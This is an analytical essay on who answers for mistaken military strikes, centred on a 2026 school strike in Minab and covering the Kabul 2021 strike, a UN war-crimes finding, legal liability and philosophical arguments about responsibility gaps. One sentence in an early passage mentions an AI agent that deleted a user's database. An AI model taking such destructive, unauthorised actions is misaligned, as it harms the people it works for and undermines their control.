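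Models may have some limited access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Even under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Those successes are hard to explain as imitation of human writing, because nothing in the conversation's text revealed the concept. But detecting an inserted concept is a much simpler task for a model than explaining why it ranked one building above another.

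Investigators trying to find out whether a model had affected the Minab target would learn more by rerunning the model than by asking it. They could run the same version on the original file several times, then change one entry, such as the building's classification or the date of its last image, and run it again. If the target's ranking fell when "naval facility" was changed to "school", they would know that the ranking depended on the classification, whatever explanation the model generated. They would need the logs, the exact version of the model, and enough runs to separate the effect of the change from the model's randomness.

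A model's admissions can still be useful. They are most useful when they name something the user can verify, and much less useful when they describe the model's state of mind. When a chatbot admits that it invented a reference, the user knows to discard it and look for a real one. If a chatbot blames a time zone for a mistake, the user can check that explanation against the booking. Lemkin's agent was right that it had deleted the database, and he could start looking for a way to recover it.

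It is an open question whether a chatbot has a state of mind to describe. The New Republic states confidently that nothing a bot says about ethics is really ethics, while the post on AI Included, which Claude wrote, calls it "a genuinely open question" whether Claude experiences anything like trouble. Claude's post is no better as evidence than the answer Harris read out, but many philosophers and scientists also consider the matter unsettled. Ashktorab and colleagues set the question aside by suggesting that a chatbot may produce "quasi-apologies", words that would count as an apology if a person sincerely said them. If models do have feelings, people may owe them some consideration, and researchers would still have to find out whether models describe those feelings accurately.

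## Who has answered for mistaken strikes

Officers, agencies, companies and governments can answer for a mistaken strike by opening their files, losing their jobs or paying compensation, which a chatbot cannot do. Often they have done none of these, even after strikes in which AI had no known role.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, near the end of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a Californian aid group, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces had received warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota. Analysts followed Ahmadi's car by drone for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he was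 loading for explosives.

CENTCOM first said that it had removed an imminent threat, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". A New York Times investigation published on 10 September contradicted this account. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, admitted that the strike was a mistake, apologised and said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and this tragic outcome." Military records that the newspaper later obtained show that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the explosion, so officials had reason to doubt the strike while they were still defending it in public.

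Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on the strike in November. He found errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. He found no violation of the law of war and left discipline to the commanders. McKenzie, who had called himself fully responsible, and another general then sent Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin recommendations that included no punishment. Austin accepted them in December. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help in leaving Afghanistan.

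One reasonable argument against punishing honest mistakes is that frightened staff will hide them. An institution that accepts this argument has to show in some other way that the deaths mattered. After the Kabul strike, the main result was the Pentagon's larger programme for preventing civilian harm, and Hegseth later dismantled most of it.

No published account gives AI a part in the Kabul strike. Other American mistakes that did not involve AI had quite different consequences.

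| Strike | Time until officials admitted a mistake | Discipline | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 1 day | One CIA officer dismissed, six reprimanded | $4.5 million for the dead and injured, $28 million for the building |
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | 3 days | 16 service members, none prosecuted | $6,000 for each death |
| Car in Kabul, 2021 | 19 days | None | Offered, amount not disclosed |
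| School in Minab, 2026 | No full admission after 272 days | None announced | None announced |

China is a major power, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the Kunduz hospital, had given American forces the hospital's coordinates and could campaign after the strike. Ahmadi's family and the families in Minab had far less influence in Washington. Four cases are too few to prove that influence explains the differences, but the use of AI does not explain them, since three of the four did not involve it.

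### Minab from March to November 2026

After the preliminary inquiry pointed to American forces, the Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads CENTCOM, came closest to a public admission on 19 May. He said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. In June President Trump said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In the reported remarks, neither man said who had made the mistake.

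Members of Congress have tried several ways of getting the report of the investigation into the Iran school strike. In June senators added a provision to the annual defence policy bill that would withhold travel money from Hegseth until the Pentagon submits the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The provision also covers information about American strikes on boats (Stassis, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran.

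Representative Sara Jacobs introduced a provision in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone this deadline by not declaring the report complete. The Straits Times reports that, according to officials, the investigation has been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon still describes it as ongoing. A fixed date would prevent such a postponement, as would the Senate's limit on travel money, which penalizes delay. Even then, the committee might receive a secret document that the families could not read.

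The Pentagon has some legitimate reasons to be careful, since a full report could reveal intelligence sources or prejudice a later trial, but those reasons do not require it to withhold the main cause. Said presented his findings on Kabul 66 days after the strike, though he had only one car and a much smaller group of people to examine. The reported plan to wait for the midterm elections had nothing to do with intelligence sources. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the country should admit its mistakes and fix them.

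Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Vice President JD Vance has said Republicans lost their majority because of the war, so voters in a sense judged it, but without the Minab findings. Adam Smith, who expects to lead the House Armed Services Committee next year, has promised oversight of the war, according to The Korea Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026). His committee will be able to issue subpoenas. Hegseth also faces an attempt to impeach him, which he calls a sham.

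The report had still not appeared by 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The article quotes a father named Zarei, who searched morgues and hospitals for four days before he found the remains of his son Ali. He wants to know how and why a country with the best satellites attacked the school, and he wants President Trump to apologise and stand trial.

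### The UN mission's finding

In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council set up a group of independent experts to investigate abuses in Iran. On 17 September 2026 this fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, which the United States denies carrying out. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction, and the finding is not legally binding. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of committing crimes against humanity against protesters, so its findings against the United States are hard to dismiss as bias toward Iran.

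The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and did not stray from the neighbouring base. It found no sign that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that American forces had not properly verified the intelligence they acted on, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation traces the target to an old database label and does not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true if planners believed the commander was in a building their records already listed as military. In that case, the report of his presence could explain why planners wanted to strike that morning, so it would matter who made the report and how.

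The mission's most important conclusion about guilt concerns the attackers' state of mind. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, reports its view that the United States acted recklessly and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". Shalev writes that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It therefore had to infer what American officers knew from what anyone could have seen, such as the painted walls and the playground. These features are good evidence that the officers should have known the building was a school, but weaker evidence that anyone in the approval chain realised it might be one.

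Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict. One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which fits the bombardment of a whole district better than a guided missile aimed at one building. An attack on a single building that turns out to be a school looks more like a direct attack on a civilian object, a different crime that usually requires proof that the attacker meant to hit such an object. The mission's supporters can reply that an attack is also indiscriminate when the attacker has not established that there is a military objective to aim at.

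Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes White House spokesperson Anna Kelly, who responded to the findings by accusing the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that the United States had left the council and gave the findings no credibility. Neither quoted reply explains how a school came to be on the target list.

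### What each party says it answers for

CENTCOM has talked mostly about future improvements. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve civilian harm mitigation, and in October it hosted a symposium on the subject with experts and foreign allies. It has not publicly explained who checked the Minab site before the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the label, has apparently not explained why its records were never corrected.

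CENTCOM can blame the DIA for supplying a false record, and the DIA can reply that CENTCOM had to verify the record before using it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that American doctrine assigns part of this duty to CENTCOM's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander who approves the strike. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command, but a lawyer who sees only the old label will take the target for a naval building and find no legal problem.

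Palantir has said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute wrote in March that such systems include functions for flagging old data and prompting further checks. If Maven had this function and someone left it off, she would count that as a breach of the duty to take precautions. The military would be responsible for the breach, because planners choose which data sets the software uses. If Maven had no such function, or if users were unlikely to find it, Palantir would have more to explain.

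Anthropic has said, both in Dario Amodei's interview about the strike and in court, that it does not know how the Pentagon used Claude. It can't explain records it has never seen, but it signed the contract that left it without access. It could have asked for a security-cleared inspector to read the logs after any strike that killed many civilians, though the Pentagon might well have refused, given how it reacted to the two exceptions Anthropic did ask for. Even without secret files, Anthropic could test how often Claude leaves out the date of a record when it summarises a target file, and publish the result.

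### Criminal responsibility

A strike can break the law of war without being a war crime, and even when it is a war crime, there may not be enough evidence to convict any particular person. The crucial difference in the Minab case is the state of mind of the people involved. An officer who approves such a strike acts with intent if she knows the building is a school and wants to destroy it. She is reckless if she suspects that it may be a school and goes ahead anyway, and negligent if the possibility never occurs to her but a careful officer would have checked.

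According to Just Security, the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of that standard. Bo thinks a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. In her view, the failures in Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the people choosing the target had not at least accepted the risk. According to an article in Lawfare, sufficiently reckless attackers may also be guilty of a war crime, and investigators should ask whether Hegseth's staff cuts helped make the attack possible. The writers disagree partly because the sources of law set different standards. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute's general rule is stricter.

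Bo's argument would be strong if the people who approved the target had looked at recent pictures of it. But the published evidence suggests that they relied on the file. If so, the painted walls could not have made them suspicious. Recklessness would be easier to show higher up, among people who knew that many records were old. Investigators would need to find out whether anyone told the commanders that analysts had run out of time to update all the records.

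Large target lists make it harder to assign responsibility for mistaken strikes. Suppose a commander knows that 1% of 1,000 old records are wrong. Any one building is 99% likely to be what its file says, so approving it may look reasonable. But about ten buildings on the list will be something else, and if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one record is wrong is above 99.99%. The law usually applies to each attack separately, which makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for the overall risk.

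Someone may also have had a chance to stop the later missiles. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound in quick succession (Bloomberg counts two on the school and its grounds). After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room. If anyone on the American side saw the result of the first strike in time to redirect the later missiles, that person may have known far more than the planners did. If all the missiles were already on fixed courses, accountability again depends on the planning.

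Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security describes the test as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors such as a defense secretary, but sets a lower one for military commanders, who can be liable if they "should have known". The lower test would not help much in the Minab case, because a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime, and there is no crime if everyone below him made an honest mistake.

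Finding a court would be difficult even if the evidence were strong. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but prosecutors could then also examine the killing of protesters in Iran. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. American courts can try war crimes under a federal statute, which requires intent and excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. The Justice Department would have to bring the case, and the law lets the secretaries of defense and state advise it on whether to prosecute.

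Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. But the offence applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a contractor. Prosecutors would also have to connect the failure to a particular person. Several analysts reviewed the building over the years without correcting the record, and each could say that others had missed the same thing.

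### Claims against governments and companies

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any soldier is guilty of a crime. Under a rule that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, a state that breaks the law of war owes compensation. A compensation claim suits Minab better than a criminal trial because it requires only a failure to take feasible precautions. The claimants would not need to identify the officer who failed to check or prove what he was thinking.

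Claimants again have difficulty finding a court that can hear the claim. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air 655 and later settled, but its case relied partly on a treaty from which the United States withdrew in 2018. On 24 November 2026 a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a suit by the Minab families against the United States, ABC Color reports. States normally have immunity in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in war, and the United States is unlikely to pay voluntarily. A judgment could create a public record, but a court in a country at war with the defendant will struggle to persuade outsiders that the record is impartial.

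The families would probably do no better in American courts. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it had linked to chemical weapons. The owners said the link was false and sued, but in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected their case, ruling that judges may not second-guess a president's decision to attack. American law also bars most claims for damage caused by combat.

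Suing the software's maker would run into a similar problem. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the companies that helped build Aegis, and a federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992. It reasoned that a state at war owes no duty of care to the people it attacks, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against its suppliers would defeat the purpose of that rule. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects contractors whose equipment follows a government-approved design, if they disclosed the dangers they knew about. Families suing Palantir could argue that Maven is a commercial product that the company largely designed on its own. They would still have to overcome the 1992 ruling and show that a fault in the software contributed to the strike.

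A practical reason to protect suppliers is that companies might refuse to sell to the military, or charge far more, if every mistaken strike could lead to a lawsuit. But the government is immune too, so when a faulty display leads to a mistaken strike, the victims can be left to bear the entire loss. Congress could compensate victims from a public fund and let the government recover some of the money from a supplier when an inquiry finds a design fault.

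Victims depend mostly on payments that the Pentagon can choose whether to make, and relatives cannot appeal its decision. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments. The full annual amount would come to about $19,000 for each of the 156 people whom Minab's prosecutor counts as dead. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family says it received nothing, even though the military had confirmed a civilian death.

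### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines that learn can leave nobody who deserves blame for the harm they cause. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may change its own rules through experience, so its maker cannot predict what it will do and its operator cannot correct it in time. In his view, nobody is then responsible if it causes harm.

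Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the machine might make its own choices, and so would blaming the commander, who did not control the choice of target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

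Minab does not fit this argument well. No machine-learning system is known to have chosen the school, and people could have caught the error at several points by checking a recent photograph. The difficulty is that many people each contributed a little to the error, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. This problem can also arise in a large office that uses paper files, as it did in the Belgrade bombing.

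Lavender comes closer to the case that worried Matthias, because nobody may be able to say exactly why it gave a particular man a high score. But according to the officers' account, the army had measured the list's error rate before relying on it. Its commanders could not predict which names were wrong, but they could expect thousands of mistakes. They chose to use the list anyway, and they can answer for that choice. Part of Matthias's worry remains even when it is clear who made the policy, because the commanders might still have only a very poor explanation to give a particular family. A woman who asks why the army thought her brother was a fighter may learn only that his phone records resembled those of other men.

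The usual reply to the argument is that people who deploy a system remain responsible for it. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers and military and civilian leaders share responsibility because they set the limits within which a weapon acts. Russia's drone in Zaporizhzhia supports this reply, because people chose to send it to a petrol station in a city, whatever its software selected there.

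Sparrow can object that this holds commanders responsible for events they could not control. But a commander who may reject software with an unknown error rate controls the risk, even if he cannot control each output. A junior officer who has been told to treat the output like an order has much less control, so responsibility for the resulting mistakes should lie mainly with whoever gave that instruction. This reply to Sparrow is strongest when it moves responsibility up to the people who chose the system, its threshold and the time allowed for review.

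### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the blame for an automated system's failure can also move down to people who had little control over it. She compares these operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. Much of the public criticism focused on the pilots.

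The military cases only partly support Elish's account. Early leaks about Iran Air 655 blamed the crew, and Hawley reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who directed the Patriot batteries in the second shootdown of 2003. But nobody was disciplined in either case, or after the Kabul strike. The military protected its operators as well as itself, usually by attributing the deaths to flawed procedures or the confusion of combat. Belgrade fits her account better, because the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer even though other reviewers had also missed the mistake.

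The Minab case could still end the way Elish describes. Dereliction of duty may be the charge most likely to succeed, and it is easiest to prove against someone with a narrow, written task, such as the officer who turned the DIA's record into coordinates. The people who let the database decay or cut the civilian harm team made broader decisions, which are harder to describe as neglect of a specific duty. A court-martial could therefore convict an officer who did fail to check and leave those decisions unexamined. The analyst who noted the changes in 2019 could also be blamed for not updating the official database, despite having noticed more than most of the others. To judge either person fairly, investigators would need to find out what the software displayed, how many targets each reviewer had that day, and whether reviewers could have got more time if they had asked.
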